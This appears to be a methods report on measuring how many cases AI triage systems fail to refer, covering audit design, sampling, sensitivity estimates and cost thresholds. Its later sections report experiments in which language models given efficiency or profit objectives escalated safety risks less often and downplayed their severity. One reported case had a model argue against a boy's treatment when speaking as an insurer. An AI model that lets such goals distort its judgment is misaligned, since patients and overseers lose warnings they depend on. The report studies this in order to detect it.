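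Dermatologists also miss cancers, so DERM's miss rate should be compared with theirs. In one study NICE considered, DERM detected 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists looking at photographs detected 97.0%. In another, DERM detected 96.0% and dermatologists seeing patients in person detected 93.8%. The confidence intervals overlapped in both studies, and NICE's committee agreed that there was no evidence that DERM was less sensitive. But neither study tested for equivalence. In the first, DERM missed 6% of cancers, twice the dermatologists' 3%, and its confidence interval included miss rates as high as 15%. A 20% margin like the Swedish one would have allowed a miss rate of only 3.6%.

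The 2024 draft of NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* called for more research before the NHS used DERM. The final guidance allows the NHS to use it for three years while the company, Skin Analytics, gathers evidence. It also recommends that a health professional review lesions in people with black or brown skin as well, because there is little data for them. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* tells hospitals that only the company has to gather the evidence.

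NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) sets out what evidence the company should collect. In March 2026, NICE moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of dermatologists using photographs from "essential" evidence to evidence that "further supports" a decision. DERM's effect on workload and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin are still essential. The company could now fill both of these gaps without showing that, across all patients, DERM misses no more cancers than the dermatologists it replaces. NICE may have had a good reason for the change, since it rates the existing evidence for the comparison as better than the evidence on workload, and another part of the plan still calls data on diagnostic accuracy essential. The plan also mentions the national cancer registry as a possible data source, and linking discharged patients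 to it would give a count much like that of interval cancers.

The time saved isn't certain either. In *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, Carson, Fleming and colleagues compared 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced an AI system of this kind. They found no consistent improvement in the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis, and some trusts got worse. Other pressures could have hidden a benefit. But scarcity justifies a higher referral threshold only if the appointments saved go to patients who need them more.

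### Why the Swedish result is hard to copy

In breast screening, two experts reviewed every case before software was introduced. The Swedish trial shows that software can replace the second expert for most scans, which is a much smaller step than replacing the only one. Few other services have a second expert to replace. Many people who call NHS 111 never speak to a clinician, and most social media posts never reach a reviewer.

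Having a person check every case also costs money. DERM's maker charges £17 for its own dermatologist to check a case. If one in 200 discharged patients has cancer and the check catches three in five of those cancers (NICE heard that it could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%), finding one more cancer takes about 333 checks, or £5,700. The extra appointments are probably a larger burden. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, the dermatologists overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges, so those 333 checks would send about 150 more patients on for further review. That might be well worth it to find a melanoma but not a small basal cell carcinoma. A health service could reasonably decide against checking everyone, but it first needs to know which cancers it is missing.

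A human check also protects patients only if the person looks carefully. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 scans, half of them showing cancer, and their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% when they had AI support. With that support, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had missed. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, and the Swedish radiologists showed no such loss. But Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, show that a person can sign off on a case after barely looking at it.

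Counting missed cases takes less work than having an expert review every case, and it could be done in most of the other deployments. The Swedish researchers learned what happened to women whose scans looked normal, whereas insurers mostly hear about wrong denials from the few patients who appeal. The researchers also used missed cases to decide whether the AI passed, while the NHS App pilot reported phone queues and patient satisfaction. Their method was slow. The last women joined in December 2022 and the results appeared in January 2026, by which time a developer may have replaced the software. Delay is a weaker reason not to count misses in telephone triage, because the Yorkshire study of callers with suspected COVID-19 needed only 30 days of follow-up to find the people whom NHS 111 had missed.

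## Estimating how many cases should have been referred

Experts normally see only the cases that a load-reducing system refers to them, so a service's routine records contain plenty of evidence of unnecessary referrals but almost none of missed ones.

This is called verification bias, and it arises when a test's result affects whether anyone checks it. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* gives "referral bias" as another name for it. In the example of 10,000 contacts, the experts see the 2,000 referred cases and find that 160 needed an expert. Every case known to have needed an expert was referred, so the records give a sensitivity of 160 out of 160, or 100%, although the true figure is 80%.

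Checking a few of the cases that were not referred helps only if the calculation allows for those left unchecked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of those have a biopsy, and 50 have the disease. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have the disease. Counting only people who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 50 out of 55, or 91%. But at a rate of five in 40, about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans would have the disease. Scaling up both groups in this way lowers the sensitivity to 57%.

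The 57% estimate is right only if the 40 patients were typical of the 400. If doctors chose them because they looked ill, the scan missed fewer people than the estimate implies. The estimate also depends on very few patients. With two diseased patients among the 40, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%.

Machine-learning researchers call the same problem "selective labels", as in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026).

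Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) proved in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no statistical method can use referred cases alone to estimate how many cases should have been referred. Two services could have identical referred cases, even if none of the 8,000 other people needed an expert in one service and all of them did in the other. Any method that uses only the referred cases must give the same answer for both services, so someone has to look at some of the 8,000.

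### Running a non-referral audit

A service can do this as follows:

1. Before anyone looks at a case, write down what counts as needing the expert, and fix the software version and the rules of the audit.
2. Draw cases at random from everything the system didn't refer, including contacts that people abandoned partway through.
3. Mix in a random sample of referred cases, and hide the system's decision, score and explanation for all of them.
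4. Have two experts judge each case separately, and a third settle any disagreement.
5. Contact any patient who turns out to need the expert, without waiting for the audit to finish.
6. Reveal the system's decisions and calculate the result.

An audit of completed contacts leaves out people who abandoned theirs, and they can matter more to the estimate than those who finished. *Use of emergency departments by children and young people following telephone triage* (Kumar, Husk and colleagues, 2024) linked 348,401 NHS 111 calls about children to emergency department visits in the next 24 hours. Only 601 visits came after advice to care for the child at home, but 6,775 came after calls that the caller had ended early.

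The definition of need should specify what information the experts will use. If a patient didn't mention that her headache came on suddenly, an expert who reads only her message may well agree with the software that she didn't need a referral, and the audit will count the decision as correct. To find such misses, someone has to phone or examine at least some of the people in the sample.

The check should also be the same for referred and non-referred cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is. A service would make this mistake if it examined the referred patients in person but only read the others' notes.

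Mixing the two kinds of case makes it easier for experts to apply one standard to both. It also helps them stay alert, because only one in 200 non-referred cases is a miss, and someone who has just read 150 trivial cases will expect the next one to be trivial too.

Hiding the decision is difficult. In the Danish comparison of nurses and doctors, Graversen and colleagues had medical students cover identifying details in the recordings with beeps. The GPs on the panel still tended to rate GPs more generously, and the helpline's physicians tended to favour physicians. The panel had no nurses, so the nurses being assessed couldn't benefit from this bias, and the researchers had to adjust the results. Experts auditing software may also be biased, either against software that competes with them or in favour of software that lightens their work.

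### When experts disagree

Experts often disagree about triage. In *Development and testing of the KERNset* (Smits, Keizer and colleagues, 2017), experienced raters scored Dutch triage calls on a five-point scale. Two outside raters gave exactly the same score 45% of the time. They agreed 38% of the time on whether the nurse had judged the urgency correctly. When raters scored the same call again four weeks later, they repeated their earlier score only 55% of the time. A yes-or-no question would produce more agreement, but some disagreement would remain.

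If few cases need the expert, even small errors by the auditors can badly distort the result. Suppose each auditor recognises 90% of the cases that need the expert and wrongly says "yes" to 1% of the others. If they judged all 10,000 contacts and made their errors independently, the results would be:

| Who decides | Misses counted (true number: 40) | Apparent sensitivity (true figure: 80%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
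| One expert | 116 | 58% |
| Two experts, and one "yes" is enough | 198 | 50% |
| Two experts, and both must say "yes" | 33 | 80% |
| Two experts, and a third settles disagreements | 41 | 79% |

Verily generally resolved ties in favour of the more urgent answer, which is reasonable for a test set in which more than half the cases are urgent. In an audit of cases the AI didn't refer, most of the misses found by the same rule would be false. Requiring two "yes" votes finds fewer of the real misses, but it reduces the count of referred cases that needed the expert by the same proportion, so the sensitivity estimate is still correct.

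In practice, all three experts may misjudge the same unclear case, so the estimates in the last two rows are optimistic. The service should keep the individual votes and report how many misses were unanimous.

A service that can afford only one expert per case can correct the result afterwards. If r is the share of real cases the expert recognises and f is the share of other cases they wrongly flag, then

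true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

One expert in the table would measure a miss rate of 1.445%, which the formula corrects to 0.5%, or 40 cases, when r is 90% and f is 1%. If the service believed f was 1.2%, it would estimate only 22 cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this problem. Pinterest estimates r and f from a random part of the same sample that people also check, and puts most effort into keeping f low. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, wrongly flagging one harmless post in 1,000 makes about half of the apparent violations false.

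### How many cases to audit

If the service draws 600 of the 8,000 non-referred cases at random and the experts find no misses, the system's sensitivity could still be 80%, so the result doesn't prove that the system is safe.

If the miss rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding no misses in 600 cases would be 0.995 to the power of 600, or about 5%. An audit that finds none is fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5%, but it doesn't rule out 0.5% itself. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple version of this calculation to surgeons, often called the "rule of three". If something hasn't happened in n patients, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Here the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. At that rate, 40 of the 8,000 cases would be misses, enough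 to bring sensitivity down to 80%.

Finding a few misses also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Three misses in 600 audited cases give an estimate of 40 missed cases in total, but the 95% interval runs from about 8 to 116, so sensitivity could be anywhere from 58% to 95%.

To show that sensitivity is at least 95%, the service would have to rule out more than eight misses, a rate of 0.1%. By the rule of three, this requires reviewing 3,000 non-referred cases and finding no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that a cleverer design can't avoid this problem in general. Any audit that has to rule out m misses among N non-referred cases must review roughly N/m of them or a few times more, even if it chooses each case based on the earlier ones.

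Lawyers face the same difficulty when software decides which documents in a large lawsuit they should read. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for describing a sample by its "margin of error", which makes their estimates of sensitivity (lawyers call it recall) seem far more precise than they are. A random sample of 600 from all 10,000 contacts has a margin of error of four percentage points in the usual sense, but it would contain only about 12 people who needed the expert. If the system had referred ten of those 12, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 52% to 98%.

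An audit also takes up some of the time the system is meant to save. Two experts reading 600 cases do 1,200 reviews, which is 15% of the 8,000 reviews saved. But a larger service needs hardly any more audit cases than a small one to measure the same miss rate. If the 600 cases came from a year with 100,000 contacts, the audit would use 1.5% of the time saved.

Language models could make audits even cheaper. Dobi and colleagues report that using them cut Pinterest's labelling costs by about 95%. The team keeps the labelling model separate from the software that enforces the rules.

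### Looking harder near the threshold

The service can learn more from a sample of 600 cases if it uses the system's scores to choose them. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 non-referred cases scored just below the referral threshold, and these include 30 of the 40 misses, with the other ten among the remaining 7,000. A simple random sample would draw most of its cases from the 7,000, where misses are rarer.

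If the service instead draws 250 of the 1,000 cases near the threshold and 350 of the other 7,000, it audits one in four of the first group and one in 20 of the second. Each miss found near the threshold therefore stands for four misses, and each miss found elsewhere stands for 20. If the experts find seven near the threshold and one elsewhere, the estimate is 7 × 4 + 1 × 20, or 48. Treating the audit as a simple random sample would give about 107.

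| Cases near the threshold | Other cases | Misses found, on average | Typical error in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 (simple random sample) | 525 | 3 | 22 |
| 250 | 350 | 8 | 17 |
| 550 | 50 | 17 | 38 |

The second design is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,000. The third finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate, because it usually finds none of the ten misses far from the threshold, and when it does find one, that miss counts as 140. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, choosing posts partly by their risk score cut the width of the confidence interval by 46%. Relying on the score much more heavily made the interval almost three times as wide as this narrower one.

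If the audit skipped the 7,000 altogether, it would report about 30 misses and a sensitivity of 84%, and extra sampling near the threshold wouldn't correct this. The ten misses it would leave out are also the hardest to deal with, because the system was confidently wrong about them and a slightly lower threshold wouldn't catch them. If a software update made the system score one group of patients far too low, the resulting misses would also be among the 7,000.

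Pinterest therefore gives every post some chance of selection, including posts that have no score yet. The weights account for each post's chance of selection, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less accurate in their simulation, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate changed by less than 0.3%.

The service can sample the referred cases separately from the rest, at a different rate. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this method for document searches, and also describes dividing each group further by how likely its documents are to be relevant.

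### Other ways to find missed cases

Audits are slow to find rare misses, so most services will want other sources of evidence as well.

| Method | Advantage | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linking cases to later records | Can cover everyone | Harm that leaves no record or appears after follow-up ends |
| Counting repeat contacts | Gives results within days | People who give up or go elsewhere |
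| Reviewing appeals and complaints | Points to specific cases | People who don't object |
| Simulated patients | The right answer is known in advance | Problems nobody thought to test |
| Inserting known cases | Measures sensitivity directly | Kinds of case that nobody has caught before |
| A trial period in which experts see everything | Leaves few misses uncounted | Anything that changes after the trial |

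Estimates from linked records depend heavily on which later event counts as a miss. Sexton and colleagues studied calls that NHS 111 clinicians had marked as less urgent. They counted a call as possible under-triage if the patient later received one of the top two urgency ratings in the emergency department or was admitted to hospital. Of the 1,725 calls that met at least one criterion, only about one in seven met both, and some of the admissions had already been planned. Linked records are therefore better for finding cases to examine than for deciding which decisions were wrong. Kumar and colleagues suggest using them this way, starting with children who arrive at hospital many hours after the call and turn out to be seriously ill.

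Repeat contacts are too common to count as misses by themselves. Smits and colleagues cite research in which 47% of patients given only telephone advice later made contact again. Patients who had a better experience with the nurse did so less often. If chatbots have the same effect, a friendlier one could reduce repeat contacts without being safer. Several contacts about the same illness are a stronger warning, as they were among the Yorkshire callers with suspected COVID-19. Appeals give at best a lower limit, as the nursing-facility denials showed.

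Simulated patients can show whether a system asks the right questions. In the Dutch study that sent simulated callers to 17 centres, the researchers wrote sets of similar cases in which one answer changed the correct decision. *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* warns that looking only at the decisions can mislead, even when they are correct. A system that always advises rest will be right about the harmless version of a headache case without asking how quickly the headache came on. As with the earlier simulations, the error rate doesn't apply to ordinary callers.

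A service can also take real cases known to have needed the expert and insert them among the new ones, after removing the details that identify the patients. If the system refers 80 out of 100, its sensitivity for cases like these is between 71% and 87%. That is much more precise than most audits, because every inserted case needed the expert. But the estimate would be too high if the service used the 160 cases that the system had already referred, because the system would refer nearly all of them again. It is better to use cases from before the system was introduced and misses from earlier audits, provided the developer hasn't trained the system on them.

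The most complete method is a trial period in which the software makes its decisions in the background and experts see every case without knowing what it decided. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software that began this way, with the results hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. In the running example, a trial with all 10,000 contacts would put sensitivity between 74% and 85%.

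But a trial like this saves no expert time while it lasts. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that it can't directly show how much work the software will save. The trial also can't show how people will behave once the software's advice reaches them. Patients may learn which answers get them an appointment, and experts may begin to trust the software too much.

### Changes over time and differences between groups

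An audit result applies only to the version of the system that was audited. Suppose the experts find eight misses, and the developer changes the software so that it refers all eight. If the service then tests the new version on the same 600 cases, it may find no misses, even though the other 32 misses are still in the pool. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's rule is that cases used to improve a system can't also be used to certify it, so the new version needs to be tested on new cases.

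The miss rate can also change without an update, for example when a winter virus brings in different patients. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day for each type of content and can detect changes of about 5% to 7% from one week to the next. A practice that audits 50 cases a month will find about one miss every four months if the miss rate is 0.5%, so it could easily overlook a doubling of that rate. The practice should also watch figures it can track without an expert, such as the referral rate, the mix of complaints and the spread of scores. If the referral rate falls from 20% to 15% while the mix of complaints stays much the same, that is a good reason for an extra audit.

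The experts' standards may change as well. Including some cases from last year's audit will show whether this year's experts are stricter.

The overall miss rate can be low even if the system serves one group badly. If a group makes up 5% of the 8,000 non-referred cases, or 400 cases, a simple random sample of 600 will include about 30 of them. Finding no misses in those 30 is still consistent with a miss rate of nearly 10% in the group, or 38 people. A service worried about a particular group, such as people who used a translation tool, should sample that group more heavily and weight the results as before.

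Counts of misses by group can mislead too. Of the 493 patients in the English calls whom clinicians didn't consider most urgent but emergency departments did, 37% were children under five. Yet after Sexton and colleagues adjusted for symptoms, provider and other factors, age didn't clearly predict this kind of miss. The provider and the individual clinician mattered far more, so a service should also break its results down by site and software version.

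### What to publish beside the load saved

In *Identifying performance indicators to measure overall performance of telephone triage*, Vainio, Soininen and colleagues (2024) found 13 indicators in 57 studies, including waiting times, patient satisfaction and running costs. The accuracy of the triage decision is one of the 13 and among the hardest to measure, so a service could report many of the others and omit it. Shaw and colleagues are developing a framework for evaluating and monitoring AI triage in the NHS, and expect to finish by the end of January 2027.

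A few figures would be enough to show whether a system that greatly reduces experts' workload also misses many cases it should have referred. The right-hand column assumes a simple random audit that found three missed cases.

| Figure | Running example |
| --- | --- |
| Expert reviews saved, before the cost of the audit | 80% |
| Sensitivity, with its 95% interval | 80% (58% to 95%) |
| Missed cases per 10,000 contacts, with the interval | 40 (8 to 116) |
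| Non-referred cases audited, and how the service chose them | 600 of 8,000, at random |
| How serious the misses were | One needed care the same day, two within a week |
| Referrals that didn't need the expert | 92% |
| Groups with too few audited cases to judge | Listed by name |

The service should also give its definition of need, the software version and the dates of the audit. If it hasn't audited any non-referred cases, it should publish the same table with "not known" in the rows for sensitivity and missed cases.

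## Testing whether the goal caused the missed referrals

An audit can show that a system misses 40 cases in every 10,000 contacts, but not why. The referral rate is even less informative. If the service in the running example changes its system and referrals fall from 2,000 to 1,500 per 10,000 contacts, any of three explanations could be right.

| Explanation | Referred | Missed | Right threshold |
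| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Before the change) | 2,000 | 40 | |
| The system got better at telling cases apart | 1,500 | 30 | 1% or 3% |
| The service rationed scarce appointments | 1,500 | 50 | 3% |
| The system now refers too few | 1,500 | 50 | 1% |

In the last two rows, the system dropped 500 referrals and missed ten more people, so each of the 500 had, on average, a 2% chance of needing the expert. That is below the right threshold for referral if experts are scarce, but above it if they aren't. Even a perfect audit would find 50 misses in both cases.

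A system may refer too few cases for reasons other than the goal of saving experts' time. The developer may have copied a threshold from another service, or the model may be bad at recognising some illnesses. To find out whether the goal is the cause, someone has to change it while keeping everything else the same, or find a place where that has happened.

### Running the same cases with and without the instruction

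If a language model sorts the cases, the goal may be stated in a sentence of its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. A tester can delete that sentence and run the same cases again.

Suppose experts have judged that 500 cases need referral. Adding the instruction changes 40 of them from "referred" to "not referred", and 15 the other way. McNemar's test compares only the cases that changed:

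(40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625/55, or about 11.4

If the instruction made no difference, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely (p < 0.001). The instruction lowered sensitivity by five percentage points (25 of 500 cases), with a 95% interval of about two to eight percentage points.

Some of the 55 cases might have changed anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Running the prompt twice without the instruction shows how often this happens. The 500 cases also have to be separate, not variations on a few as in the ChatGPT Health study.

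The tester should also include cases that don't need the expert, because the instruction may save more by avoiding referrals than it loses through misses. A rise of five percentage points in the miss rate among the 200 people who need the expert means ten more misses per 10,000 contacts, or £40,000 of harm at £4,000 per miss. If a referral costs £40, the instruction would have to avoid more than 1,000 referrals to outweigh that harm. If experts are scarce and a referral costs £120, avoiding 334 would be enough.

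This test assumes that the goal affects the model only through the deleted sentence. If the developer also trained the model on decisions from an overstretched service, or rewarded it for closing cases, deleting the sentence won't undo that training. Finding no difference would then rule out the instruction as the cause, but the goal could still have caused the missed referrals through training. To check, the developer would have to train a second version without that influence and compare the two.

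A performance target may also affect an AI differently from a direct order. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) gives each scenario two versions, one that directly demands an outcome and one that only puts the AI under pressure from a performance measure. A triage service could likewise test "refer fewer patients" separately from "we judge you on the share of patients you settle without a nurse". An outside auditor would need the developer's help with either test because system prompts are invisible to users (*AISPA*, 2026).

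### What experiments on instructions have found

No one seems to have published an experiment in which an AI system was told to save clinicians' time and then given cases that experts had judged to need referral. The closest is in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), where eight language models reviewed safety documents for an invented manufacturer and had to decide whether to alert the company's board. In one document, near-accidents were concentrated on the night shift, which a manager attributed to good reporting.

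With no stated objective, the models recommended alerting the board in 74.4% of trials. When the prompt told them to maximise profitability, this fell to 60.5%, although the same paragraph warned them not to miss material risks. It also warned them against escalating routine matters, which could have caused some of the fall. A second experiment therefore left out both warnings and measured how often the models accepted the reassuring explanation. An instruction to "maximize efficiency", the objective closest to saving experts' time, raised this rate by 9.7 percentage points. A profit objective raised it by 8.3 points, and a safety objective had almost no effect.

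The paper argues that models which were merely following instructions would have become more cautious when given the safety objective. But every prompt already included company policies on reporting safety problems, so that objective may have added little. The fall in escalation matters more to a commissioner than the dispute over its cause.

The models also rated the same problems as less severe when given the profit objective. This suggests that a goal can distort a model's estimates as well as its threshold, though So acknowledges that the models may have taken "severity" to include the effect on the business.

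There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to a triage service. The test documents were ones on which a competent reviewer could reasonably go either way, so fewer alerts weren't necessarily worse decisions. When the danger was obvious, every model escalated, whatever its objective. Even on the ambiguous documents, changing the objective hardly affected three of the eight models. In a follow-up covering five industries, the healthcare result was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

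Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes a more striking example from medicine. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone for a short boy when a researcher asked it to answer as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific case for refusing it when asked to answer as an insurer. This is weaker evidence because it involves only one patient, and because asking a model to speak for an insurer invites arguments against paying.

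The choice of model can affect referrals as much as the instruction does. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then either act on them or pass the decision to a person. With no costs stated, GPT-5-mini passed about half of its decisions to a person when its chance of being right was 53%. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so even when its chance was 91%. A service that changed its model and its target in the same month couldn't tell which had affected referrals.

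### The cost ratio that a threshold implies

A commissioner can also work out from the system's decisions how large the loss from a missed case would have to be to justify them. The right threshold is the cost of a referral divided by the loss from a missed case, so a threshold of 5% makes sense only if the loss is 20 times the cost. In the running example, it is 100 times the cost (£4,000 against £40). To defend 5%, the commissioner would have to argue that the loss from a missed case is only £800, or that a referral costs £200.

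If the system has a numerical threshold, the developer can report it. But the scores may be wrong, so the service should check what share of audited cases near the threshold needed the expert. If the threshold is nominally 5% but 8% of those cases needed referral, the system in effect weights a miss only 12.5 times as heavily as a referral, rather than 20 times.

A language model may have no numerical threshold to report. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, recover one by asking a model two separate questions about each patient: how likely is it that this person needs emergency care, and should they go to the emergency department? They then find the weights that best explain the answers, using

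log-odds of referral = F × p − U × (1 − p)

where p is the model's stated probability, F is the weight on a missed emergency and U is the weight on an unnecessary referral. The model is equally likely to refer or not when p is U/(F + U). If the best fit gives F = 18 and U = 2, the threshold is 10% and the cost ratio is 9 to 1. (This ratio is one lower than the loss divided by the cost, because a missed patient at least saves the cost of a referral. The running example's 1% threshold is 99 to 1.)

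A ratio of 9 to 1 would be far too low for a service whose figures imply 99 to 1, even though it sounds safety-conscious. Yamin and colleagues found that most models' stated probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so a service would have to check them against audited cases, as it would numerical scores.

They applied the method to the cases from the ChatGPT Health study. When they stated no priorities, every model gave more weight to missed emergencies than to unnecessary referrals, but the ratio varied widely. A questionable ratio can therefore arise without anyone asking the model to save time. When they told the models how to weigh the two errors, the more capable ones mostly adjusted their referrals as asked, while some models with reasoning switched off barely changed theirs.

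Yamin and colleagues also argue that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from its implicit priorities rather than poor medical judgment. When they told GPT-5-mini, the model the tool reportedly used, that a miss was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, it caught many more of the emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. But they acknowledge that, at the same false-alarm rate, the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates should have allowed, which a high threshold for referral can't explain. The main comparison rests on the same 64 emergency responses from two scenarios, and they couldn't test the original tool.

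Asking a model to describe its priorities cannot replace this calculation. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), all the models had difficulty describing the weights that best explained their own medical decisions.

The commissioner should write down a defensible ratio between the harm of a missed referral and the harm of an unnecessary one before seeing the system's ratio. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for Nigerian primary care, varies its penalties with referral capacity. When capacity is unlimited, the penalty for a missed emergency is 50 points. When hospitals are nearly full, the penalty for referring a patient who could have stayed at the clinic is 8 points, and the penalty for a miss is moderate. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of human review from reviewers'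 time and hourly pay. That is a good start, but it leaves out the effect of using up reviewers' limited capacity.

### Comparing busy and quiet periods

If experts' workload affects referrals, similar cases should get fewer referrals when experts are busy. Hospital admissions from emergency departments are a useful comparison because doctors there decide who gets a scarce bed.

*The probability of patients being admitted from the emergency department* (Blom, Jonsson and colleagues, 2014) covers 118,668 visits to a Swedish hospital. Doctors admitted 31.5% of patients when fewer than 95% of beds were occupied and 28.7% when occupancy was above 105%. That is about 200 fewer admissions over the 7,085 visits in the fullest periods. After adjustment for age, symptoms, urgency and other factors, the odds of admission were 26% lower in those periods. Blom and colleagues write that doctors may have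 sent home people who needed a bed when the hospital was full, or admitted people who didn't need one when beds were free.

Abir, Goldstick and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of emergency department crowding on disposition patterns and outcomes*, found that the odds of admission at an American hospital were 7% lower in the most crowded hours. Patients sent home in those hours were no more likely to return within 14 days, and those who did return were not clearly more likely to be admitted.

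This is some evidence that the crowded department was avoiding unnecessary admissions, but the study could easily have missed a small amount of harm. A 7% fall in the odds of admission means the department sent home roughly 210 extra patients because of crowding, out of more than 8,000 discharged in those hours. If 20 of the 210 came back seriously ill, the return rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

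The effect isn't universal either. *Likelihood of admission to hospital from the emergency department*, a population-wide Swedish study by Tolestam Heyman, Engström and colleagues, found no such link and suggests that the effect may depend on how full a hospital usually is.

A service would run this test on an AI system by recording how many expert slots were free at each decision, then comparing similar cases decided when more or fewer slots were free. The main assumption is that patients at busy times are no more or less ill than their records suggest. A winter virus breaks this assumption because it changes the patients and the workload at the same time. A doctor's unexpected sick leave is a better test because it reduces capacity without changing who calls.

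Referral rates after a shortage are as important as the rates during it. If referrals fall during a shortage and recover when it ends, the service was probably rationing. If they stay down, it may have kept a threshold that it no longer needs. But if the software has a fixed threshold that the goal made too high from the start, referrals may not change, so the busy-period test can't detect the problem.

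### Changing the target site by site

A service with many sites can introduce a workload target at a few of them at a time, in random order. It should install the software everywhere first. Otherwise, the comparison will measure the combined effect of the software and the target, as the planned study of Patchs would if practices adopted both together.

Suppose sensitivity falls from 85% to 78% at the first sites to get the target, and from 84% to 82% over the same months at sites still waiting for it. The target's estimated effect is a fall of five percentage points (seven minus two). This assumes that sensitivity would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the target, and that the waiting sites didn't start preparing for it early. Randomizing the order in which sites get the target makes the first assumption more plausible, especially with many sites.

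Such a trial needs far more cases than the paired test, which compares each case with itself. Reliably detecting a fall from 85% to 80% would take about 900 cases needing the expert in each group, even before allowing for differences between sites. If only 2% of contacts need the expert, that means checking 45,000 contacts per group. Inserting known cases would require much less checking.

No published trial seems to have introduced a workload target this way. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba that compared fully human customer service with AI service in which people took over some chats. The experiment didn't vary a target for saving staff time, but its results suggest measuring when a referral happens as well as whether it happens. Customers were about as satisfied as with human service when a person took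 over because the AI couldn't handle the problem, but if a person took over only after customers were frustrated, ratings fell and more customers had to make contact again.

### Comparing contractors on different pay

If pay affects refusals, contractors who earn more by refusing cases should refuse more of them. But refusal rates can differ between contractors for many other reasons. naviHealth denied more nursing-facility requests than other reviewers, but its patients may have been different. English triage clinicians using the same software also varied so much that two companies with identical pay could easily have different referral rates.

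The best comparison would give the same files to several contractors on each kind of pay, without telling them which files were part of the test. Even then, companies that choose to work for a share of savings may already differ from the rest. Comparing one contractor before and after a change in pay avoids that problem, as with the English practices that admitted more patients after losing their budgets, but anything else that changed at the same time could explain the difference. No published study seems to have compared AI contractors in either way.

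The experts who judge the files should have no stake in either payment scheme. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an AI's suggestion to start a heart-failure drug and refers the patient to a cardiologist. The referral brings in money if the doctor's organisation is paid for each visit, but the delay costs it money if it is paid for quick results. The number of times clinicians overrule a contractor's software would therefore depend partly on how those clinicians are paid.

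The comparison should also separate patients by how ill they are. In a computer simulation of healthcare payment, *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) found that a mix of profit and quality incentives improved the visible performance measures while providers delayed care for the patients with the greatest needs. The delay measure was 0.29 for those patients and 0.01 for those with the least need. The size of that gap depends on the simulation's assumptions, but a contractor could produce a similar one by quickly approving simple requests and leaving difficult ones in a queue, where they wouldn't count as refusals.

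## Correcting the system, the contract and the rules

It is better to instruct a load-reducing system to cut the experts' load as far as possible while missing no more than a stated share of the cases that need an expert. The usual instruction omits that limit and so sets no point at which to stop cutting.

### A limit on misses

Suppose the service with 10,000 contacts, 200 of which need the expert, can choose between three thresholds:

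| Referred | Missed | Sensitivity | Fall in load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 4,500 | 8 | 96% | 55% |

If the commissioner requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, only the last threshold qualifies, and the experts' load falls by 55% instead of 80%. The operator can then save more of their time only by making the system better at telling cases apart.

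The commissioner should choose 95% only if the extra cases found justify the extra referrals. Moving to 95% raises referrals from 3,000 to 4,500 and finds 12 more people. At £40 each, the extra referrals cost £60,000, so they are worthwhile only if a missed case does at least £5,000 of harm. In the running example the harm is £4,000, so 90% is the best of the three options when experts have time to spare. If experts are scarce and a referral costs £120, 80% is the best.

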